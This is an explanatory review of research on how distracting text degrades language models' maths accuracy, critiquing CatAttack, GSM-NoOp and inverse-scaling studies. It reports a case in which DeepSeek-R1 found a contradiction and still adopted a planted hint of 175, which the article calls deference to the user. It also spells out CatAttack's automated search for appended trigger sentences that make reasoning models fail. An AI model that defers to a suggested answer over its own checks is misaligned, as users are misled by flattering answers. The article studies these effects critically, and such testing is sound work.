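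That large gap came from adding bulk context rather than an off-topic sentence. Chatziveroglou and colleagues filled up to 90% of the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once, with Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles. They put this material after the question and introduced it as context that the model might find useful. On average, the models gave no answer about 30% of the time, and one small Llama model never gave one. When asked how many apps were left on a tablet, one model replied with the history of an American military medal. Losing track of the question in this way is a different problem from using an irrelevant detail in the calculation, as when a model subtracts the short pencils.

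The other three additions were short. One was an odd instruction, such as to put the name of a colour before every adjective. Another was a background detail, such as that the woman eating omelettes is a fitness enthusiast. The third combined the two. The table shows how many points five of the models lost when distracted.

| Model | Bulk documents | Odd instruction | Background detail | Instruction and detail |
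|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not tested | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.6 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 21.4 |

With the short additions, o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, but the test is too small to separate them. Each condition used 56 problems, so one problem is worth 1.8 percentage points, and the models mostly attempted each problem once. Chatziveroglou and colleagues also drew a new set of 56 problems for each experiment, so a difference of one or two problems could reflect an easier draw. Each model wrote the background details for its own problems, so a weak model may have altered the problem itself when adding them.

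Some additions helped. Chatziveroglou and colleagues noticed that an odd request about style sometimes prompted several of the weaker models to show their working. In one problem, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total by the end of Wednesday. The model has to work out how far he walks on Wednesday, which is 13 miles. One model answered 11. When the prompt also told it to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out the steps and got 13.

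### CatAttack's three sentences

The sentence about cats comes from CatAttack, a study by Rajeev and colleagues. They used an automated search in which one language model proposed additions and a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3, tried to solve the altered problems. When an addition led to a wrong answer, they tried it on DeepSeek-R1. They settled on three additions that could go on the end of any problem: the advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the fact about cats, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

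The main test used 225 problems from nine sources, ranging from school exercises to olympiads, with the same sentences added regardless of a problem's topic. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller "distilled" model, which had learned to reason from R1's outputs. R1's error rate tripled, and the distilled model's rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

Each altered problem had three chances to fail, so the comparison depends on how many tries the unaltered problems had. Rajeev and colleagues are unclear about this. They write that they ran the original and altered prompts six times, but later that they calculated the baseline over ten runs per problem. They also don't explain whether 1.5% is the average error rate across those runs or the share of problems answered incorrectly at least once.

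The distilled model's baseline error rate seems to be an average. Every error rate with an added sentence is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be if the paper counted whole problems out of 200. (One problem in 225 would be 0.44%, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 25.) But the baseline comes to about 5.7 problems out of 200, and a model can fail 0.7 of a problem only on average. So the baseline seems to be the average error rate for a single try, while the combined figure covers at least three tries.

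That difference could produce most of the headline result. Chance alone could account for up to 4.4% for R1, as calculated earlier, and up to 8.3% for the distilled model by the same arithmetic. Rajeev and colleagues report 4.5% and 8.0%, so we can't tell from the combined figures alone whether the added sentences had any effect. The researchers' repeated runs of the unaltered problems should contain the data needed to find out.

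### The cat on its own

The figures for each sentence separately are more useful. Rajeev and colleagues give them as multiples of the baseline, from which the error rates follow:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Saving advice | 2.5% (1.7 times) | 5.5% (1.94 times) |
| Cat fact | 1.5% (1.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
| Hint of 175 | 3.0% (2.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
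| Any of the three | 4.5% (3.0 times) | 8.0% (2.83 times) |

The cat fact made no difference for R1, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that adding it to any maths problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

One possible way out is that the columns of their results are in a different order from their list of sentences. They number the results "Trigger 1" to "Trigger 3" without repeating the wording, and the table above assumes that the order is the same. The text supports that assumption, at least for R1, because it names the hint as the most effective addition and R1's highest figure is in the third column. But the order doesn't rescue the abstract. No single sentence more than doubled the error rate of either model, so the claim can't be true of the cat fact whichever column it belongs in. (Nor can any sentence be the most effective for both models, as the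 text has it, since R1's highest figure and the distilled model's are in different columns.)

Averaged over the three sentences, the failure rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points for R1 and 1.3 for the distilled model, a difference of a few problems. With the hint, R1 apparently failed six problems out of 200 instead of three. Chance would produce six or more failures about one time in twelve if every problem carried the same risk, and less often if a few hard problems caused most of the errors. The clearest case is the saving advice with the distilled model, which led to 11 failures against an expected 5.7. Chance would produce that about 3% of the time, although one such result among six comparisons isn't very surprising. But none of the six failure rates was below the baseline, so a small real effect seems more likely than none.

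Rajeev and colleagues also compare the nine sources of problems and suggest that some are more vulnerable than others. For the distilled model, the highest figure for any source is 2%, and several sources are at 0.5%. These percentages add up to the model's total of 8.0%, so they must be shares of the whole test. The comparison is therefore between about four failed problems and one.

The press simplified the result further. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* attributes the tripled error rate to simple phrases like the one about cats. heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models* reports that the error rate rose by more than 300% "when all three triggers were used", which sounds as if each problem contained all three sentences. The models saw each sentence separately, and a problem counted as a failure if the model got it wrong with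 any one of them.

### What the wrong answers look like

In one example from Rajeev and colleagues, the cat fact is added to a problem that asks for the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. The correct answer is 7/128, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 7/32. DeepSeek-V3 was the cheaper model in the search and isn't a reasoning model.

Their example of the hint is stranger. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. If Bob weighs $B$ and Jim weighs $J$, then

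$$B - 3J = \tfrac{1}{4}B, \quad\text{so}\quad J = \tfrac{1}{4}B \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{5}{4}B = 200,$$

which makes Bob 160 pounds. According to the paper, the hint of 175 changed the model's answer from 171.43 to 160. In other words, the model was wrong before the hint and right after it. Either the two numbers are the wrong way round, or the dataset's official answer was wrong and the search counted a correct solution as a failure. A wrong official answer wouldn't create a difference in the main test, because it would count against the model with and without the addition. But the example is no evidence that hints do harm.

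A geometry problem is better evidence, and it shows what happened when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work. In triangle ABC, AB is 86 and AC is 97. A circle around A with radius 86 cuts side BC at B and at another point, X, and both BX and CX are whole numbers. The task is to find the length of BC, which is 61. Without a hint, R1 found the correct answer in a response of 2,346 tokens. When given 175 as a hint, it used 16,420 tokens and answered 175.

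Rajeev and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning trace, but the written solution shows several steps. A standard theorem gives CX × BC = 97² − 86² = 2,013. The model instead wrote CX × BX = 2,013 and got BC = 94. It then tested 94 with another theorem and found a contradiction. A careful student would then look for the mistake, but the model wrote that the problem suggested an answer of around 175 and gave 175.

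The check exposed a wrong result instead of merely confirming the first answer. The model then went wrong by using the hint to choose its answer instead of going back to the faulty equation. This is arguably deference to the user rather than distraction, since the model correctly interpreted the hint as a suggestion about the answer. It is also a single case, and a written solution can differ from the reasoning that produced it.

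The printed example for the saving advice is much weaker evidence. R1 correctly answered a calculus problem asking for a range of values without the advice, but got it wrong with the advice. The wrong solution omits a condition that the interval has to satisfy, and it doesn't mention savings or 20%. The advice may have caused the error indirectly, or it may have been one of the mistakes that R1 makes on 1.5% of its attempts anyway, and one pair of answers isn't enough to tell which.

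### Longer answers

The added text seems to affect the length of responses more than their accuracy. Rajeev and colleagues compared each response to an altered problem with the response to the original, and counted how often it was at least 50% longer. They included two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, but the March 2025 version of the paper reports only response lengths for these models, not error rates.

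| Model | Over 1.5 times the original length | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Distilled model | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

A reasoning model can write 3,000 tokens on one run and 6,000 on the next with the same prompt, so some responses would have doubled in length without any addition. The table doesn't compare two runs of the unaltered problem, so we can't tell how much of the 16.2% for R1 is due to the added sentences. The distilled model's figures seem too high for variation alone to explain, but that is a guess about how much its responses vary.

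If the lengthening is real, it is evidence against the idea that the models make these errors because they check less. Short additions may still lengthen the reasoning while very long ones shorten it. Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily include more of the right kind of checking. In the triangle problem, the response with the hint was seven times as long and still had the faulty equation at the end.

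### The later version

Rajeev and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by the AI software company Weights & Biases, the work presented at a conference that year used 1,000 GSM8K problems and covered more models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. Some models became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer.

A larger set of problems would address the concern about sample size. But the 700% figure is another ratio, so readers can't calculate how many extra errors the distraction causes without knowing the starting error rate.

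Weights & Biases also report that telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, which agrees with what Shi and colleagues found for Codex. Further training on the added sentences made some models less likely to be misled by those sentences, but new ones still caused failures. If that result holds up, the models had learned to ignore particular sentences rather than to work out which parts of a problem matter.

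The reasoning models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have since replaced them, so the error rates here shouldn't be taken as estimates for current systems.

### The claim that humans ignore it

Rajeev and colleagues write that the added sentences have no connection to the problems, "so humans ignore them when instructed to solve the problem". They state this as fact, but the March 2025 version of their paper describes no experiment in which people solved the problems with and without the sentences.

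During the search, Rajeev and colleagues checked whether the altered problems that had apparently led R1 to a wrong answer still had their original meaning, and then solved the problems themselves. Only 60% had kept their meaning. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from their own, so roughly half of the apparent successes were real.

This is a sound way to remove bad test items, but it can't measure how distractible people are, because the solvers were the researchers who had designed the attack. They knew each problem contained an addition meant to mislead and were looking for it. They also don't report their own error rate or how long they took.

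The claim may well be true of the cat fact, and most readers will feel sure that it is. It is less obviously true of the saving advice in the problem about Kim's store. It is doubtful for the hint, because a pupil who has just found a contradiction in her own working might welcome a number from the teacher. Shi and colleagues were more careful in 2023, when they introduced GSM-IC by citing psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children, and even of adults.

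## Experiments that add unneeded but plausible numbers, and the dispute over whether they are irrelevant

The fact about cats had no measurable effect on DeepSeek-R1, but results are very different when the added text contains a number and concerns the people or objects in the problem. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study done mostly at Apple. They reported that one extra clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Critics have since argued that many such clauses are relevant to the problem.

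### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 problems, which they called GSM-Symbolic. They made a second set, GSM-NoOp, by adding a statement to the templates that looks relevant but requires no calculation (a "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing).

In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama 3 8B, which is not a reasoning model, both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

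The models saw eight worked examples before each problem. These are some of their scores, in percent:

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Distraction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

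The "65%" is a difference in percentage points, and it seems to compare Phi-3-mini's score on GSM-NoOp with its score on the original GSM8K test, 83.7%. That comparison includes the effect of changing the names and numbers. The clause alone cost 62.7 points. (Some of the smaller models' scores also look unreliable. The basic and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores with and without the clause, to the decimal, although they differ by 13 points on the 100 original problems. One row may be a copy of the other.)

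Both reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, lost accuracy. O1-preview lost about half as much as GPT-4o, but o1-mini lost nearly as much as GPT-4o, so training a model to reason at length did not reliably protect it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the errors to training, the second of the five explanations. They suggest that practice problems in the training data contain only necessary information, so models learn to turn every statement into an operation. They report that models often treated a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context.

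They also used worked examples to try to teach the models to ignore the irrelevant clause. In one version, all eight examples were variants of the same problem without the clause, so the model could have copied the steps. In another, the examples were different problems that each contained an irrelevant clause, with solutions that ignored it. Neither kind helped Llama 3 8B or Phi-3, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with the second. The first kind helped some weaker models considerably. These are small models, and a stronger one might have learned more from the examples.

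### Statistics and meaning

The conclusion about pattern matching also rested on a second finding, that models did worse when only the names and numbers changed. Later work casts doubt on that finding. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the 25 models, all with openly available weights. Using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others, they found a significant change in only 8 of the 20. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for about half of those cases.

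Mirzadeh and colleagues had already answered similar criticism in a later version of their paper. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in performance between versions is a concern. They acknowledge that people also make slips but say, without giving measurements, that people's performance varies extremely little on school arithmetic.

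Długosz and colleagues left the irrelevant clauses out of their analysis, and the objection would be weak there. GPT-4o's score dropped by 31.8 points on problems with these clauses and varied by only about 4.5 points between sets of 100 such problems, so chance can't explain the drop. The dispute about GSM-NoOp is over what the clauses mean.

### Why mention the small ones?

People normally expect a speaker to mention something because it matters, and the philosopher Paul Grice made this expectation central to his account of conversation. Suppose a neighbour tells you how many kiwis he picked, adds that five were rather small, and asks how many he has. Size doesn't change a count, so the remark can affect the answer only if he means to leave out the small ones, perhaps because he can't sell them. On this argument, 185, the total without the small ones, is a reasonable guess at what he meant.

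Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, argue that people write mathematics for other people, and that how they write it carries information beyond the symbols. They list logically unneeded information among the cues that can affect interpretation, and suggest that some of the apparent brittleness of language models may be sensitivity to such cues.

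Their experiments show that models are sensitive to how mathematics is arranged. In the first, GPT-4o wrote word problems from pairs of equations that were equivalent but ran in opposite directions, then tried to recover the equation from each problem. It recovered the original arrangement 52% of the time and the reversed one only 0.2% of the time, so the problems preserved information about the arrangement, which doesn't affect the solution. In the second experiment, the usual order of steps in a rule or proof was more predictable for four smaller models than other valid orders in nine cases out of ten.

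The two experiments make it plausible that a model could respond to the apparent purpose of a clause, but neither included an unneeded fact, so they don't show that this happened with the kiwis.

The published examples support the argument to different degrees. In one, a café charges $9 for a loaf of sourdough and $3 for a muffin. The question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered 63 − 24 = $39. Because the donation is phrased as a condition of the question, many people would probably think they were meant to use it.

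The mistake in the inflation example is much harder to excuse. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, and the task is to find what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291. O1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year ago. A reader may wonder why last year's prices are included, but the question is about what he pays now, and no sensible reading of it leads to $261.90.

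The argument also has to apply to people, such as those in Lawson and colleagues' experiments who added the prices of things Joey didn't buy. If they were wrong to add those prices, subtracting the small kiwis is wrong too. A solver who is unsure what the speaker meant can say so by giving both answers, 190 with the small kiwis or 185 without them, but o1-mini wrote only that the five had to be subtracted.

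### Removing the doubtful clauses

If ambiguity causes the errors, they should disappear without the ambiguous clauses. In a 2026 re-test, Benjamin Sturgeon removed such clauses and published the audited problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so he had to make new clauses. He took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant but plausible statement with a number to each. He gave the model the three published examples as a guide to style and instructed it to avoid ambiguity. After he discarded malformed clauses, 945 remained.

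Two models, Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The main analysis used only the 117 clauses (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 called truly irrelevant.

In one of the clauses it kept, a store gives 15% off "for purchases of 50 or more anchors", but the customer in the problem buys fewer than that. If she buys 20 anchors at $5 each, she pays $100, while a solver who applied the discount would answer $85. The clause contains a percentage and the word "discount", which Mirzadeh and colleagues said models turn into a multiplication. A reader can tell from the text alone that the discount doesn't apply, because 20 is less than 50.

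One of the rejected clauses, from a basketball problem, says that officials later reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and confirmed them as 2-pointers, not 3-pointers. If Qasim had 10 three-point baskets, he would have 30 points without the clause and 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 27 with it. Anyone who knows basketball would answer 27 and be marked wrong under the answer key. The clause is relevant in the sense used here, because removing it changes the correct answer.

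Sturgeon tested GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With all 945 clauses, he found almost the same drop as in the original paper. With the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 had kept, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and he could not distinguish any of them from zero. The same was true of the larger set that Claude Opus had accepted, about 36% of the clauses.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the same model lost 31.8 points in 2024. Newer models may well handle such clauses better, but GPT-4o did badly on one set of clauses and well on another, so the difference must come from the clauses rather than from improvements in models.

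The results also suggest that the models don't use every number indiscriminately. Another clause that passed the audit says that 4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. Since the models lost at most 2 points, they must have ignored nearly all the numbers in clauses like this one, based on what the clauses said.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

The audit doesn't settle how well models judge relevance, because a model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses were irrelevant. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o come from the same company and learned from much of the same kind of text, so an irrelevant clause that confuses one may also confuse the other. If GPT-5.5 labels such a clause ambiguous, the audit removes it and doesn't count GPT-4o's error. This filtering would produce a small drop in accuracy even if both models judged relevance poorly, as long as they made similar mistakes.

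Some of the rejected clauses suggest that this happened. GPT-5.5 rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" because the problem would then contain two prices. But it kept a clause saying that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, because the question was about a later period. Both clauses state facts about the past that have no bearing on the present. The old sale price is also very similar to last year's prices in Liam's problem, which o1-preview got wrong. An audit this strict might have removed that problem, and with it one of the clearest errors in the original paper.

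The two auditors agreed poorly by the usual measure. Cohen's kappa compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two auditors' kappa was 0.32. One kept 12% of the clauses and the other kept 36%. If kappa refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, they would agree on about 61% of clauses by chance, and a kappa of 0.32 means they actually agreed on about 73%.

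The low kappa is less damaging than it looks, because the auditors' acceptance rates were so different that it couldn't have been higher than about 0.40. The same figures imply that Claude Opus accepted roughly 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. So the auditors mostly agreed about which clauses were safe, but disagreed about how much doubt was enough to reject one. Both models could still be wrong, though, and Claude Opus was judging clauses that it had written.

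The sample is also small, with only 117 problems, so each one is worth 0.85 percentage points. If distraction truly lowered a model's score by 4 points, the model would still lose no more than two problems about 15% of the time. Hickendorff's Dutch pupils scored 3 or 4 points lower when a problem included an unneeded number, so 117 problems are too few to tell whether the models are any less distractible than the pupils. The set that Claude Opus accepted is better in size, with about 340 clauses.

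The re-test also cannot show how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. Sturgeon takes the similar drop on his unfiltered set as evidence that his clauses resembled Apple's. This inference is reasonable but weak, since two sets can lower scores equally for different reasons. One set might contain many clauses that change the answer, like Qasim's baskets, while the other contains many that don't, like Liam's inflation. Settling the question would require releasing the original clauses.

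Answers from people would supply the independent standard that the audit lacks. Several people who had not seen any model's answers could solve each problem with its added clause, and others could solve it without the clause. If nearly everyone ignored a clause that a model used, the model would be at fault, but if half of them subtracted the small kiwis, the fault would lie in the wording. Researchers would not have to discard the doubtful cases, because they could compare how often people and models used each number, a direct comparison that is also missing.

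### Making distractors that keep the answer

Writing and checking clauses by hand is slow, so other researchers have tried to automate it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo add a condition to a GSM8K problem while keeping the original solution valid. The model then checked its own work in four further steps:

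1. Does the condition bring in a new quantity?
2. Does it make the problem harder?
3. Does it fit the story and relate to things already in it?
4. Does it avoid faults such as ambiguous pronouns or an open hint that it doesn't matter?

When a condition failed, the model received the reason and tried again.

Some of the added sentences are clearly irrelevant. In one problem, Maila is reading a 120-page book, and the question is how many pages she should read tomorrow. The added sentence is that each page has 30 lines. In another, Tina works 10-hour days, and the added sentence is that her employer deducts $2 for transport from shifts of less than 4 hours. Like the bulk discount on anchors, the deduction clearly doesn't apply.

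The process also caught an added condition that changed the answer. In a problem about Betty saving for a wallet, the model had added that her grandparents later gave her another $2, which meant she would need $3 instead of $5.

The other checks are less reassuring. The prompt for judging difficulty begins by stating that the two problems have the same solution, which might be false. In one published case, the explanation for rejecting a condition refers to a three-digit serial number, but the condition shown is a 10% service fee. The rule against open hints bans phrases such as "but he doesn't buy any", which make a problem easier but also show the reader that the number isn't needed. Removing them makes a clause both more distracting and more ambiguous.

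Yang and colleagues tested one model, Llama 2 7B, which is old and small and doesn't reason at length. Its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 40.2%, a larger drop than on two earlier collections of altered problems. They take this as a sign that their problems are of higher quality, but it could equally mean that they are of lower quality, because an added condition that accidentally changes the answer also lowers the score. No person checked how many conditions did this. Other researchers avoid this problem by building puzzles in which a fact is guaranteed to be irrelevant.

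### Newer tests

In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) tested reasoning models more recent than o1. They took 1,250 school problems in Bangla and added three types of plausible distractors, illustrated here with Maya's pencils. The first gives a number for someone else (Maya's cousin has 7 pencils). The second measures something the question doesn't ask about (each box weighs 80 grams). The third describes an event with no effect (Maya planned to buy 3 more boxes but didn't). The altered problems contained 2.7 distractors on average.

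They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the two collections of problems, the 4B model lost 19.9 and 15.1 points, and the 8B model lost 17.5 and 14.2. Gemma 3 12B, which is larger but not a reasoning model, lost 22.5 and 23.6. The reasoning models lost somewhat less, but their scores still dropped substantially.

The 8B model's average response also grew, from 2,074 tokens to 3,662 on one collection and from 1,802 to 3,534 on the other. Like the longer responses in CatAttack, this increase is evidence against reduced checking as the cause. However, the researchers capped responses at 7,168 tokens, so some of the errors may come from responses that were cut off before reaching an answer.

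Ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of these errors, because the third type of distractor explicitly states that the event didn't happen or was undone. Error rates on this type still ranged from 27% to 86% across the models. The two Qwen models got between 12% and 22% of the unaltered problems wrong.

It is difficult to judge how clean the other distractors were. GPT-4.1 checked that the answer stayed the same, and then one researcher, a native speaker of Bangla, reviewed each problem. The final set has 3,685 of a possible 3,750 problems (98%), whereas GPT-5.5 kept 12% in Sturgeon's re-test. Either these distractors were far better or the check was far more lenient. Part of the difference surely comes from the question asked, since it is easier for a distractor to pass when the test is whether the answer stays the same than when it is whether a reasonable person might use the number. *BanglaMATH*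 (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) also tested Bangla problems, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 lost about 20% with two distractors.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, come closest to separating the effect of the number from the effect of what the clause says about it. They rebuilt GSM-NoOp with a person helping to make the clauses, then wrote a second version of each problem that kept the numbers and length but replaced the distracting description with a neutral one. In the kiwi problem, the neutral clause might mention five kiwis without calling them small. They describe the neutral clauses as less distracting, which again suggests that an unneeded number does more harm when the words around it imply a calculation. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, is not a reasoning model.

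Both sides of the dispute can explain that result. The neutral clause would help a model that has learned to subtract whenever some items differ from the rest, but it would also help one that tries to infer what the speaker meant. A third version of the problem could distinguish these explanations by keeping the five small kiwis and adding that small kiwis count like any others. The model should then answer 190 if it had misunderstood the speaker, but still answer 185 if it had learned to subtract whenever items differ.

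## Experiments that vary the length of reasoning and of the context

Reasoning models often wrote more when researchers added text to a problem, in CatAttack and in the tests with Bangla problems. The extra reasoning might help a model recognise that an added number is irrelevant, or give it more chances to use that number. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) investigated this by varying how long models reasoned about a question that needs almost no reasoning.

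### A question whose answer is always two

Gema and colleagues wrote questions that name two things, such as an apple and an orange, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. They inserted one to five distractors in the middle of each question. In 2,500 questions the distractors were numerical statements, such as probabilities, and in another 2,500 they were pieces of Python code that suggested some other way of counting.

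In one of the numerical questions, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they came from abroad, and a 61% probability that the board game was a present from your friend and the video game from your friend's friend. Your friend thinks it highly unlikely that you have more than 38 games, and highly likely that the number is divisible by 2. How many games do you have?

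The researchers compared reasoning of different lengths in two ways. To impose a length, they switched reasoning off or gave the model a token budget and told it, in capital letters, to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. To study natural length, they mentioned no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They then calculated the accuracy at each rank across all the questions.

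With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered the numerical questions correctly almost every time. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, whether the researchers imposed the length or let the model choose it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further when it chose the length. With five distractors, it was about 70% when the reasoning was shortest and 30% when it was longest. The researchers used a compressed version of R1, which may be less accurate than the full model. OpenAI's o3 stayed near 100% when the researchers imposed the length and slipped only slightly when it chose its own, though it also tended to write shorter reasoning traces than the other two models.

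Accuracy that falls as a model reasons for longer is called inverse scaling with reasoning length. On the numerical questions, the nine models behaved as follows:

| Model | Imposed length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Falls | Falls |
| o3-mini and o3 | Near 100% throughout | Near 100%, with a slight fall for o3 |
| o4-mini | Rises with several distractors | Falls with several distractors |
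| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises with some reasoning, then levels off | Falls |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Falls most |

The models ranked differently on the Python questions. When the researchers made them reason at length, Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80%, R1 showed no significant change, and o3 improved, although from a lower starting point.

### Long because wrong, or wrong because long

Accuracy falls most steeply when the length of reasoning isn't controlled, but these falls can't show that long reasoning causes errors. Ranking the answers to each question separately by length removes the differences between easy and hard questions, but not the differences between attempts at the same question. An attempt that has already gone wrong will tend to be long, because a model that treats the irrelevant percentages as relevant has to search for a formula that fits them.

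Suppose a model goes wrong early in 30% of its attempts, and those attempts are always longer than the successful ones. The shortest of five answers is then wrong only if all five attempts went wrong, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The longest is wrong if any of the five went wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Accuracy would fall from 99.8% for the shortest answers to 17% for the longest, a steeper drop than R1's, even though the extra length caused none of the errors.

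The test is better when researchers set the length of the reasoning, because the difficulty of the attempt then has less influence on which answers are long. For R1, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and o4-mini, accuracy fell with longer reasoning only when the models chose the length, which suggests that many of their answers were long because the model was already having difficulty. The evidence isn't conclusive, since asking for more reasoning lengthened the traces only modestly.

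Gema and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave the nine models logic puzzles in which the solver uses dozens of clues to work out which person in a row has which hobby, sport and favourite flower. When the models chose how long to reason, accuracy fell with longer reasoning for all nine. When the researchers imposed the length, accuracy rose overall with longer reasoning for four models and showed no clear trend for the other five. If long reasoning itself caused the errors on these puzzles, imposing it should have lowered accuracy in a similar way.

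The Claude models provide the best evidence that longer reasoning can cause errors on the counting questions, because their accuracy also fell when the length was imposed. But the instruction changes more than the length, since a model told to use thousands of tokens on a question about two games could infer that the question is harder than it looks. The Claude models still did worse with longer reasoning under a gentler prompt, which stated the budget but added that the model didn't need to use all of it. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the prompt still mentions a large budget. Stopping the same trace at several points and asking for an answer each time would avoid the problem.

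### From 2 to 26

Gema and colleagues print parts of a trace in which Claude Opus 4 reasons about the board game and the video game. Without extended reasoning, the model answered 2 and used the friend's remarks as a check, noting that 2 is well below 38 and divisible by 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it also reached 2 early on and remarked that it was making the problem too complicated. It then returned to the percentages, because such precise numbers might hint at something more complex. It looked for an even number below 38 that it could connect with them, and found 13 × 2 = 26. It later concluded again that there were simply two games, but then went back to the percentages and answered 26.

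Revision overturned the correct answer, 2, twice in this trace, whereas the model would have kept it if revision mostly confirmed first answers. The trace fits better with the explanation that the distracting text is still in the prompt whenever the model goes back. It also fits the researchers' observation that the models tried to use all the information in the prompt, since the final answer here includes the argument that "calculate" calls for doing something mathematical with the numbers instead of just counting.

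The wording may have contributed to the error. The friend's remark about 38 games concerns the quantity the question asks for, and would be strange to say to someone who plainly owns two. A reader could reasonably suspect that the two games named at the start are only part of a collection, but should then conclude that the total is unknown. Ambiguity might therefore explain why the model abandoned the answer 2, but not why it settled on 26, because no reading of the problem turns a 13% probability of being imported into 13 games.

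Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose, although the question stayed equally easy. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people perceive difficulty differently, but they did not test people. In Lawson and colleagues' experiments, people also made more mistakes when harder prices led them to expect a difficult sum, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

Another set of questions tests the effect of resembling a well-known problem. One describes a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The models often recognised the birthday paradox, a well-known problem in probability, and tried to apply its mathematics. When the researchers set the length of reasoning and added more distractors, accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for o3. They suggest that the extra text made the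 famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model answered the question actually asked.

### When longer reasoning did no harm

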